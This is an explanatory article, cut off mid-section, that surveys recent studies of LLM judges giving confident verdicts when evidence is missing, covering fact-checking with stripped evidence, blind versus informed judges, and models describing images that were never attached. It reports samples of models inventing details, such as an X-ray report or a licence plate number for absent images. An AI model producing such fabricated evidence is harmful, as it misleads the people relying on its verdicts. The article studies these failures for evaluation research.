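# Why LLM judges give confident verdicts when evidence is missing

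## What an LLM judge is, and what it means for evidence to be missing

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, used as a grader. It reads some material and returns a decision about it, such as a mark for an exam answer or a ruling on whether a factual claim holds up. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic scores, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. A language model can follow a written marking scheme and apply it to as many cases as the budget allows.

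An LLM judge can also apply the scheme when part of the material is missing. If a passage has been dropped, or a record has no entry on the point being judged, the judge can still return a verdict in the usual format with a fluent explanation. Research on how often this happens and why is recent, and most of it consists of 2026 preprints with small samples.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). Here x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it (a marking scheme, a reference answer, a source document) and ŷ is the verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique. In this basic form the judge cannot open a file or look something up, so its only evidence is x and C, apart from whatever the model retained from its training. The *packet* is everything the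 judge can read for one decision, and the *answer options* are the verdicts that its instructions allow.

Suppose someone asks the chatbot on a town's website when the library closes on Saturdays, and it answers "4 p.m." To check the answer, a program gives an LLM judge the question, the answer and the library's opening-hours page, and tells it to choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". The judge returns "correct" and cites the line "Saturday 10–4". This is a *decided verdict*, one that takes a side or gives a score, and the opening-hours page supports it.

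Now suppose the program copied only the top of the page, so the packet's version stops after Friday and the packet has no evidence about Saturday. The judge should reply "not enough information", which is an *abstention*, a reply that leaves the question undecided. If it returns "correct" anyway, it has given an *unsupported verdict*, meaning it decided even though the packet lacks the evidence to establish the answer. Researchers sometimes create this contrast on purpose by running the same judge with the source material that the check requires (the *informed judge*) and without it (the *blind judge*).

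Some LLM judges grade benchmarks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models decline questions that have no answer, used a small Llama model to decide whether each reply amounted to declining. In fact-checking, a judge reads a claim together with passages of evidence. The judge studied in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) chooses between "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence". Other judges look for mistakes in the recorded runs of AI agents, which are systems that act by calling tools such as a booking database. Developers also use verdicts to filter synthetic training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning, as You and colleagues describe, so an unsupported pass can reward behaviour that nobody checked.

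### Four ways for evidence to go missing

The library page that stops after Friday is a case where some of the input never reached the judge, though nobody meant to leave it out. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, traced a similar loss in a pipeline that turned recorded agent runs into text for a judge. An agent can act without writing a message, by filling in a structured field that calls a tool. The conversion program copied the messages but skipped that field, so a step that consisted only of a tool call reached the judge as a blank. The checksums on the packets still matched, because a matching checksum shows only that the text has not changed since it was recorded. In other pipelines, the information was never in the log. You and colleagues point to workspace files, database records and live web pages, whose state a transcript may not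 capture. A log can therefore look complete and still disagree with what the agent left behind.

Experimenters create a similar gap deliberately by withholding the decisive passage. Pavlíček and colleagues started with packets that mixed the evidence annotated for a claim with passages written for other claims, then removed the annotated evidence. The remaining passages still looked like evidence but were about something else, so abstaining was known to be correct, and any procedure that still reached a verdict did so without support. Some designs also instruct the judge how to treat the missing material. One of the judges in *trajectory-judge* (2026) is given only the goal that a customer-support agent received and the reply it sent. Its prompt includes the line "Not being able to see the steps is not evidence of a failure," which is true, but it is not evidence of success either.

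The packet may also contain a document that looks as if it should settle the question but has no entry on the point. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges that check whether a technical standard cited in an answer is still in force, with help from a list of which standards replaced which. If a standard has been replaced but the list omits the replacement, a status line drawn from the list falsely reads "in force". The paper also tested the wording "no replacement recorded", which is true but misleads in the same way any reader who takes a gap in the list for a fact about the standard. A missing entry is good evidence that a standard is still in force when the list is complete, but weak evidence when the list has lost half its links, as in this experiment.

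Finally, the source material may be complete while the work being judged leaves something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies clinical notes that omit a fact from the consultation's transcript. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deletes a required step from a worked solution and asks the judge whether the answer follows. In such cases the judge usually has enough evidence to give a verdict and shouldn't abstain. A judge that has both the transcript and the note can conclude that the note is incomplete, so a pass is the unsupported verdict. Much the same is true of the list of standards that doesn't mention the replacement, since Shah and colleagues also gave their judges the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, from which a careful reader could often infer it. The natural measure for such studies is the share of faulty items that the judge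 passes.

Omitted steps also present a hard case, because any competent reader can fill some gaps without effort. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* grants that passing a solution is defensible when the rest of it implies the deleted step, since the question was whether the answer follows, not whether every step is written out.

### A right guess, and a judge that has to guess

Suppose the judge with the truncated page returns "correct", and the library does close at four on Saturdays. The verdict matches the *reference label*, the verdict that the dataset counts as correct. But the packet doesn't support the verdict, because nothing in it shows whether the library closes at four or at one. A judge that accepts "4 p.m." because libraries often close around then would also accept it for a library that closes at one. Xia and colleagues make a similar point about agents. The labels in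 their benchmark are based on complete runs, so when a judge flags a blank step and the label also marks an error, the agreement does not show that the judge detected anything.

*Prior knowledge*, which the model brings from training rather than from the packet, complicates this. For example, a judge can confirm that Paris is the capital of France without a packet. Because models are often right from memory, Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat a decided verdict on a stripped packet as a clear error. Whether a judge may use memory depends on its instructions, and Xia and colleagues told theirs to use only the supplied packet. Either way, calling a verdict unsupported is a weaker claim than calling it false, because it means only that the verdict could not be established from the packet alone.

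Some judges have no way to abstain. The prompt in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) asks whether a customer-service agent completed its task and accepts only true or false, plus a confidence between 0 and 1. A scoring template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a whole number from 1 to 10. If the evidence needed for a verdict is missing, a judge using either format will give an unsupported verdict unless it breaks the format, and most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the answer options. For this reason, Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, treats the options as a contract and leaves forced choice out of scope. If the contract includes "not enough evidence" and the judge still takes a side, the judge is at fault. A judge forced to choose can partly signal the problem by reporting low confidence, but this helps only if the next program in the chain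 reads the confidence field.

### Faults that resemble it

*Fabricated evidence* is a statement in the judge's explanation about material that it never received, such as "the page lists Saturday hours as 10 to 4" when the judge saw only the truncated page. A verdict can be unsupported without any such statement. The explanation "Saturday is not listed, but 4 p.m. is plausible" describes the page accurately, but the judge should not have given the verdict. The distinction is harder to apply in an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical derivations. One solution moves from "Operational" and "Dispensers" to "Controlled" without citing the rule that connects them, and judges marked the step valid, perhaps because they supplied the rule themselves. That verdict is unsupported, but it involves fabrication only if the judge's explanation makes a false claim about the solution, such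 as that it cites the rule.

A judge can also err when the evidence is present. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that was given the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The evidence packet contained a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic validation rule then found no passage supporting that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final output would wrongly suspect that evidence was missing.

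A judge is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about eight in ten of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. A judge can be poorly calibrated even when nothing is missing from the packet. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges' confidence generally overstates their correctness. A well-calibrated judge can still give unsupported verdicts. Suppose a judge receives blank packets, answers true or false at random with a stated confidence of 0.5, and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but all its verdicts are unsupported, and it should have abstained if it had that option.

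When evidence conflicts, nothing is missing. Xu gives the example of the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The packet held a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refuted". Further searching would not fix that error, because both strands of evidence were already in the packet. The distinction is less clear in a second dataset from the same paper, which joins Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, one supporting a claim and the other refuting it. Xu concedes that some of these conflicts may be ordinary updates, in which case a date on the claim would settle which passage applies. The apparent conflict is then arguably a gap, because the packet lacks the date.

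### Two measures

To count unsupported verdicts, we first have to sort the cases by whether the packet contains sufficient evidence. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a rater, which can be a model, to decide this. Pavlíček and colleagues use the dataset's annotations and treat a packet as sufficient if it contains a complete set of the annotated evidence. The basic measure is the *unsupported-verdict rate*, the share of cases without sufficient evidence on which the judge returns a decided verdict. Its counterpart, the *over-abstention rate*, is the share of cases with sufficient evidence on which the judge abstains.

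Suppose a judge handles ten library questions, six with the complete page and four with a truncated one, and replies as follows.

| Packet | Decided, right | Decided, wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Insufficient evidence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The judge gave a verdict in three of the four cases with a truncated page, so its unsupported-verdict rate is 3/4, or 75%. Two of those verdicts happened to be right, but they still count as unsupported. The judge abstained on one of the six cases with a complete page, so its over-abstention rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a useless judge that always abstains would have an unsupported-verdict rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%. These figures are reversed for a judge that never abstains. Plain accuracy can't replace the two rates because it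 counts lucky guesses as correct. This judge got six of the ten cases right, but would have got only four if it had abstained on every truncated page.

Published papers use different names for these quantities and sometimes different denominators. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an abstention rate over the cases that call for abstention. This rate equals one minus the unsupported-verdict rate, or 1/4 here. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, defines abstention recall with a denominator that also includes wrong answers to answerable questions. For the ten replies in the table above, that recall is 1/(1+3+1), or 1/5, so the "false answering rate" is 80%.

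Studies also differ on what counts as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that merely express uncertainty or caveats. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for a reply that declines and then answers anyway. For a judge with fixed answer options, it makes sense to count the verdict field, because the next program acts on it. A judge that expresses doubt about the Saturday hours in its explanation but returns "correct" has therefore not abstained. The count should also use the judge's own reply, before any validation rule changes it. Otherwise the Labor Day case would be counted as an over-abstention, even though the judge had returned a definite verdict.

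## Experiments that take the evidence away from fact-checking judges

Fact-checking suits these experiments because its datasets record which evidence settles each claim. A researcher can remove that evidence, leave the claim and the instructions unchanged, and see whether the judge still rules the claim true or false. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web sources and chose a label. The judge reads these questions and answers as evidence.

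### Unrelated passages in place of the evidence

The sample has 300 claims, which annotators had labelled supported (105), refuted (105), not enough evidence (45) or conflicting (45). Each claim had a full packet and a stripped packet of the same size, usually eight passages. The stripped packet held only passages written for other claims. A keyword-matching method picked the passages whose wording was closest to the claim being judged, and the researchers left out any whose own claim looked like a paraphrase of that claim. The stripped packet therefore covered similar topics, and nothing in it showed that the passages belonged to other claims.

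The prompt included the line "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge" and instructed the judge to answer "not enough information" when evidence was missing or partial. It also stated that a passage about a different thing with the same name does not count as evidence.

Two versions of Qwen 3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, judged all 300 stripped packets. One has about 9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and the other about 27 billion.

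| Judge | Took a side, of 300 | "Refuted" | "Supported" | Matched the reference label | Same verdict with the evidence restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43 (14%) | 32 | 11 | 27 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 21 (7%) | 14 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Both judges abstained on the great majority of claims. When they did take a side, they usually chose "refuted", which the prompt may partly explain. It allowed "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim, but "refuted" if they contradicted any part of it, so a stray passage was more likely to lead to "refuted" than to "supported". Each judge ran only once, in a compressed form and with its reasoning output switched off, and the rates could be different under other settings.

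The 9B judge took a side about twice as often as the 27B judge. But even with the real evidence in the packet, the 27B judge answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, against 93 for the 9B judge. Because it gave that answer more often in general, the result doesn't show that it was better at detecting missing evidence.

Some of the 9B judge's 43 verdicts and the 27B judge's 21 evidently had some basis, so calling them all fabrications is too strong. The verdicts matched the reference label in 27 cases (63%) for the 9B judge and 17 (81%) for the 27B judge. If the verdicts had been unrelated to the claims, only about 35% should have matched, since "supported" and "refuted" are each the correct label for 105 of the 300 claims.

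Leftover passages may explain some of these verdicts. For example, one claim in the sample is that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, while the share in its annotated evidence is 8.2% to 10.9%. If the stripped packet contained a passage written for another claim about Kenyan tourism, and that passage gave a figure near 10%, the judge would have good grounds to answer "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues acknowledge that a leftover passage may bear on the claim, so 43 and 21 are upper limits on the number of unsupported verdicts.

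The other possibility is prior knowledge. The claims were public and fact-checkers had written about them, so some may have appeared in the models' training data. A verdict based on memory violates the prompt and is unsupported, but it doesn't necessarily misrepresent the packet. Separating memory from leftovers would require a third run in which the judge receives the claim without any passages, and the study didn't include one. Its measures also can't count fabricated evidence, because they cover the verdict and not the explanation.

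The least defensible verdicts given without the evidence are probably those that differed from the same judge's verdict with the full packet. These were ten of the 9B judge's 43 verdicts and four of the 27B judge's 21. The missing evidence may not explain all of these differences, because changing only the order of the passages also changes some verdicts.

The passages left in a stripped packet can be barely related to the claim. In one packet, the claim was "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", and one of the eight passages named a prank website called React 365 as the source of an unrelated news story. Both judges abstained, but a multi-role procedure that the paper also tested accepted the passage as refuting the claim.

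### Claims that never had enough evidence

Removing passages creates an artificial gap in the evidence, but AVeriTeC also includes claims that annotators researched and still could not settle. Xu gave judges all 35 such claims from the development set, each with the annotators' complete set of questions and answers and no filler. Unlike eight passages about something else, this evidence is on the right subject and may come close to an answer. Another 50 claims labelled insufficient came from VitaminC-Mixed, Xu's set of 250 claims based on Wikipedia edits.

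The four judges were two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. Each could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The table shows how many claims labelled "insufficient" each judge answered with "supports" or "refutes". The counts are calculated from the published rates, and the ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small samples.

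| Judge | AVeriTeC, 35 claims | 95% interval | VitaminC-Mixed, 50 claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 (9%) | 3–22% | 19 (38%) | 26–52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 (20%) | 10–36% | 21 (42%) | 29–56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 (29%) | 16–45% | 22 (44%) | 31–58% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 7 (20%) | 10–36% | 24 (48%) | 35–61% |

The samples are so small that a single AVeriTeC claim moves a judge's rate by almost three percentage points. The intervals of all four judges also overlap, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The gap between the two datasets is harder to attribute to chance, since every judge took a side more often on VitaminC-Mixed, though it's unclear why. Xu treats VitaminC-Mixed as a constructed stress test, not as an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

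A model's rate can also depend on which provider hosts it. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a second provider with the same prompt and claims, 62 of 279 comparable verdicts changed. That check covered the whole AVeriTeC sample and not just the 35 insufficient claims, but with so few insufficient claims, a few changed verdicts could reorder the column.

Another caveat is that the prompt describes "conflicting" at length, with four conditions that should trigger it, an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". It gives "not enough information" one line and no example. Xu regards all the reported rates as lower bounds because the prompt so strongly discourages taking a side. A comparison with a neutral prompt supports this for claims labelled conflicting, since all four judges took a side on them more often. But the comparison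 did not cover the insufficient claims, where the effect of the long description is harder to predict. It may make a judge more cautious overall, or it may lead the judge to answer "conflicting" when the right answer is "not enough information".

An older panel in the same paper, which decided by majority vote among three models, gives some idea of the second effect. On the 35 insufficient claims, it answered "not enough information" 24 times, took a side 6 times and answered "conflicting" 5 times. Xu doesn't count "conflicting" as taking a side, but it is still a statement about the evidence, and a packet that doesn't settle the claim may not support it either. Pavlíček and colleagues would have counted "conflicting" as a decision, though their two judges never gave that answer on a stripped packet.

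Some of the labels may also be wrong. Xu planned an independent human review of the AVeriTeC sample but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims and agreed on 10. In a separate pass, one reader found that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be definitely true or false, for instance because they gave no date or used a word like "unfair" without giving a standard for it. The trial was mainly about conflicting evidence, but vagueness also affects judgments about missing evidence, because how much evidence is enough for a vague claim depends on how one reads it. A few of the verdicts in the table may therefore be defensible.

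Pavlíček and colleagues also tested claims whose evidence was insufficient to begin with. Of their 300 claims, 45 carry the label "not enough evidence", and both judges saw these with the annotators' own items in the packet. The 9B judge correctly abstained on 33 of them and the 27B judge on 38. They therefore gave some other verdict on at most 12 (27%) and 7 (16%) respectively, since a few replies failed to follow the format. These shares are roughly double the 14% and 7% for the stripped packets, and they fall within the range that Xu found on AVeriTeC. This suggests that judges are more likely to give an unwarranted verdict when the evidence is relevant but inconclusive than when it is about something else. It is only a hint, because the study was not designed to test this and the two sets of claims are different.

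### The same judge with and without the source

The experiments so far count how often a judge gives a verdict when it should abstain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines how good the verdicts are when the judge must always give one. It compares blind and informed judges on several public datasets. Both received the text under review and a list of error types to look for, and on some datasets they also received the user's question. Only the informed judge saw the source, so any difference in the verdicts should come from access to the source, apart from random variation between runs.

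The paper opens with a case from RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written by assistants that look up passages before they reply. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that it could not tell from the passages. A judge that could not see the passages read this careful-sounding answer three times and found no error. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

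For the main comparison on RAGTruth, three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) read 250 answers in which human annotators had marked errors, plus 50 without errors. The judges had to quote whatever they thought was wrong, and a program compared their quotations with the marked text, character by character. Two quantities matter in this comparison. *Precision* is the share of the quoted text that annotators had also marked, and *recall* is the share of the marked text that the judge quoted. The score, F1, combines them:

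F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If a tenth of an answer is wrong and the judge quotes the entire answer, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.1, so its F1 is about 0.18.

The best blind judge reached an F1 of 0.217, while judges with the source scored between 0.336, from a mid-tier judge, and 0.476. The blind judges mainly erred by flagging too much. In answers with no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text, compared with 25% to 57% for the informed judges. Missing evidence can therefore lead judges to flag correct text, as well as to pass text they should have flagged.

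The second comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. The judge only had to say whether each claim was supported. It was scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items it flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. In the paper's results on news summaries, for example, a blind judge flagged 93% of the false sentences but left alone just 20% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was only (0.93 + 0.20)/2 = 0.565.

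On LLM-AggreFact, the best judge without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, and the worst judge with it reached 0.775. The most expensive of the three models cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores without the document differed by no more than 0.022. Among these three models, a more expensive one did not make up for the missing document. The source helped less in other tests. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on long summaries, which suggests that a judge can be given the source and make little use of it.

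The blind score of 0.587 isn't directly comparable with the results on the stripped AVeriTeC packets, where 63% and 81% of the decided verdicts matched the reference label. The Qwen judges could abstain on those packets and decided only 43 and 21 of 300 claims, presumably those where they had relevant training data or a useful passage. The blind runs counted every item, including those where the judge had no relevant information. The items also differ, since a model may have learned about a public claim on Kenya's economy in training but is unlikely to have learned whether a particular article supports a particular sentence.

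Prior knowledge can even make a blind judge worse. On a set of question-and-answer pairs, the blind judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question with the answer, and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question leads the judge to form its own answer and grade against it. They also note that the two prompts were worded differently, so this explanation remains a guess.

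An unrelated source caused a different kind of harm. Given passages from a different RAGTruth item instead of the true ones, the judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but it also raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 12.4. With the true source, it found 92% and raised 7.5. A small language model matched complaints to errors in this test, so these figures are less reliable than the F1 scores. With the wrong passages, the judge seems to have complained more about everything and incidentally caught some real errors. In contrast, the Qwen judges mostly abstained when they got unrelated passages, as their prompt told them to.

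These complaints can make responses worse when another system acts on them. In one test, a model revised its own responses using a judge's report, and a program measured the share of the user's constraints that the responses met. When the judge had not seen the user's instructions, a harsher condition than most deployed judges face, the share fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without a report, the share rose to 87%. On a question-answering task, where the judge saw the question but not the source, the revised answers were also worse than the originals.

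However, the design does not measure abstention. In the RAGTruth runs, a judge that found nothing to quote had in effect passed the answer, whether it had verified the text or had no way to. The results therefore show how much worse the judge performs without the source, but not how many of these verdicts it would have withheld if given the option.

### Choosing between an answer and a refusal

A judge may also have to recognise that somebody else lacked evidence. *Does Context Matter?* (Austin Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025; not the Xu cited above) includes this task in ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of responses. The judge sees a question, some context and two responses, and picks the better response. In one of the benchmark's eight parts, the context does not answer the question. One response refuses to answer for that reason, and the other gives an answer that a language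 model invented for the benchmark. The judge should pick the refusal. In another part, the context does contain the answer, so the refusal is wrong, much like the assistant's reply about the second floor. A judge that always favours refusals would do well on the first part but fail the second.

The benchmark as a whole was hard for judges. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and the best model trained specifically as a judge scored 51.4%. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right response both when that response comes first and when it comes second, so random guessing would score well below 50%. These totals cover all eight parts of the benchmark, including comparisons of completeness and brevity, so they don't show how often judges succeed on refusals alone. The models are now several generations old.

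Unlike in the other tasks, the judge here has everything it needs, since it can read the context and see that the answer isn't there. If it prefers the invented answer, it has failed to check the response against that context. A judge might do this check well and still give unsupported verdicts of its own, or do it poorly and yet avoid giving them.

### Why the rates differ, and what they leave out

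The main strength of a withholding experiment is that we know the evidence is missing, because the researcher removed it or annotators had already searched for it and found none. We don't have to work out afterwards whether the judge had enough evidence to reach a verdict. Comparing the same judge with and without the evidence also shows how much its performance depended on that evidence.

Such an experiment cannot show how often evidence is missing in real use, because the researcher decides how often to remove it. The share of all cases that end in an unsupported verdict is the share of packets with a gap multiplied by the rate of unsupported verdicts on those packets. If that rate is 20%, unsupported verdicts make up 1.4% of all cases when 7% of packets have a gap, and 8% when 40% do. In AVeriTeC's development set, 35 of 500 claims (7%) are labelled as having insufficient evidence. But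 people had searched the web for each claim, and a pipeline with a weak search step or a broken file conversion could easily have many more gaps.

The rates run from 7% of stripped packets for the larger Qwen judge to 48% of VitaminC-Mixed claims for Mistral Small 4. This difference can't be attributed to the models alone, because no judge appears in both studies, and the studies also differ in their instructions and in how close their packets come to an answer. Pavlíček and colleagues forbade judges to use memory, while Xu's prompt doesn't mention it. Xu's prompt also introduces the packet as "supporting evidence" and asks the judge to explain "how the evidence supports your verdict", which assumes that the evidence supports something. Nobody has tested whether that wording matters, but it probably doesn't encourage a judge to abstain.

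What remains in the packet probably matters a good deal, and the experiments may be easier than real cases because eight passages about other claims are fairly easy to recognise as irrelevant. A real packet might lack only the sentence needed to check the claim. Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this when they removed the three sentences nearest to each statement under review, about 11% of the source, and gave the judge the rest. False complaints about error-free answers nearly tripled. Many of those complaints may have been fair judged by the packet alone, because the text that supported the statements was gone, but the judge could not tell from the packet that the source had once contained it.

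## Experiments with a missing image, missing sound or a text that breaks off

A missing image or a message that breaks off mid-word should be easier to notice than a few sentences missing from a long source. Several studies from 2026 tested models on gaps like these. In two of them, one on images and one on speech, the models answered questions rather than judging work, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

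### Questions about pictures that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) collected 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any picture to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered 20 subjects, including skin lesions, licence plates and bird species. A good assistant would reply that no picture had arrived.

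On average across the subjects, the models described the missing picture without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray and found nothing acutely wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified it. In a judge's explanation, such details would count as fabricated evidence.

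The exact rate depends on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which read each reply and decided whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every reply that did neither counted as a "mirage", so an evasive reply that described nothing would count too.

The wording around the question also mattered. Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", which implies that there is such evidence, and most models then described nonexistent pictures in 90% to 100% of cases. The models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' chat apps than through the APIs, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one made them describe nonexistent pictures more often again. Automated judging usually runs through APIs, with a fixed template that may list an attachment even when the file didn't arrive.

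Models can also do well on questions about images without seeing them. The table gives accuracy with and without the images on three multiple-choice tests. The figures without images are calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 1,042 microscopy questions | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
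| MedXpertQA-MM, 2,000 medical questions | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, 1,730 academic questions | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues report that, across six tests and four models, accuracy without the images was on average 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. Part of this is due to chance. On the one test with only yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. The first two tests in the table have five options, so guessing would give 20%, and the models did clearly better than that. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without the images exceeded what the images added in every case, but this is false by their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, where the model got 32.1% without the images and the images added 36.7 points.

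The rest of the accuracy must come from the wording of the questions and from prior knowledge. To see how much the wording can contribute, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, with the images left out. On a held-out part of that test, it outscored the leading image models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the image.

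Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this notice in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model behaving as if it can see an image exploits patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they acknowledge that they didn't look inside the model to confirm this. The comparison covers only one model, and the notice also asked it to explain its choice, which may have affected the answers. Because the notice asked for a guess, the comparison doesn't show how often a model would decline to answer if told only that the image was missing.

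### Recordings that do not contain the answer

A recording can be on the right subject and still omit the fact needed to answer a question. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this, using recordings of 40 people reading encyclopedia paragraphs aloud. The recordings answer 141 of the 376 written questions, and people wrote the other 235 to look answerable. In a smaller pilot test, a model asked who printed Luther's writings of 1521 named Johann Gutenberg, who had died in 1468.

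One of the two systems, Qwen2-Audio, processes sound directly. The other transcribes the recording with a program called Whisper and passes the transcript to a text model, Qwen2.5. Each system ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to use only the audio and to reply with a set sentence if the information was missing.

| System | Answered an unanswerable question, ordinary prompt | Same, with permission to abstain | Refused an answerable question, with permission to abstain |
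|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.0% | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | 87.2% | 67.7% | 11.3% |

Permission to abstain helped, but both systems still answered more than two thirds of the questions that had no answer in the recording. They had done much better in the pilot test, which used a synthetic voice and mostly model-written questions. There, with the same permission, Qwen2-Audio answered 7 of the 40 unanswerable questions and the transcribing system answered 1.

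To find out why, Nesterenko and colleagues gave both systems the same 126 unanswerable questions twice, once with a synthetic reading of each paragraph and once with a human one. The transcribing system answered 11.1% of them after the synthetic reading and 65.9% after the human one. Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6% and 72.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the transcribing system's higher rate on human speech to transcription errors, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". The size of the effect may be specific to this setup, since the study used a single synthetic voice and small models from one family. But the result suggests that a judge that works from transcripts could abstain much more reliably on clean test recordings than on real ones.

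When asked each unanswerable question ten times, Qwen2-Audio either answered every time or declined every time on 92% of them, so disagreement among its answers predicted its failures no better than chance. A simple statistical model that used Qwen2-Audio's internal activations from before it replied did better, scoring 0.773 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score is the best of 16 variants and is based on only 25 negative examples, so it is probably somewhat too high.

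These two studies show that language models often answer when the evidence is absent, but the rates they report do not carry over to judges. A user who asks about an X-ray implies that there is one, whereas a judge is usually instructed to check something. A judge also sees somebody's answer, which may help by giving it specific claims to look for, or mislead it by supplying details that should have come from the missing picture.

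The speech study includes one small result about judges. A judge graded answers to answerable questions, using the transcript and a reference answer. Removing the transcript lowered the judge's agreement with human graders from 94% to 90%, a difference of about four answers out of 93. The drop was probably small because the judge still had the reference answer.

### Judges that receive a black image

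In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had each judge read a question, an image and an answer, write feedback and score the answer from 1 to 10. The judge then scored the same answer again after the researchers had changed the input. Three tests replaced the image with a black one, left the question blank, or did both. These tests measured what the researchers call *integrality*, which means that a judge takes every part of the input into account. Two other tests swapped in an unrelated image or an unrelated question, and four made changes that should not affect the score, such as rotating the image.

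For the removals and the swaps, the measure is how much of the possible fall in score took place. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, it is

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over answers with y above 1

Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how far a judge's score for an answer falls when the image is replaced with a black one, as a fraction of the largest possible fall. If the score drops from 9 to 7, it has fallen by 2 out of a possible 8, so BD is 0.25. A drop to 1 gives a BD of 1, and an unchanged or higher score gives 0. Lee and colleagues treat a high BD as good, because a judge that cannot see the image should no longer give the answer a high score.

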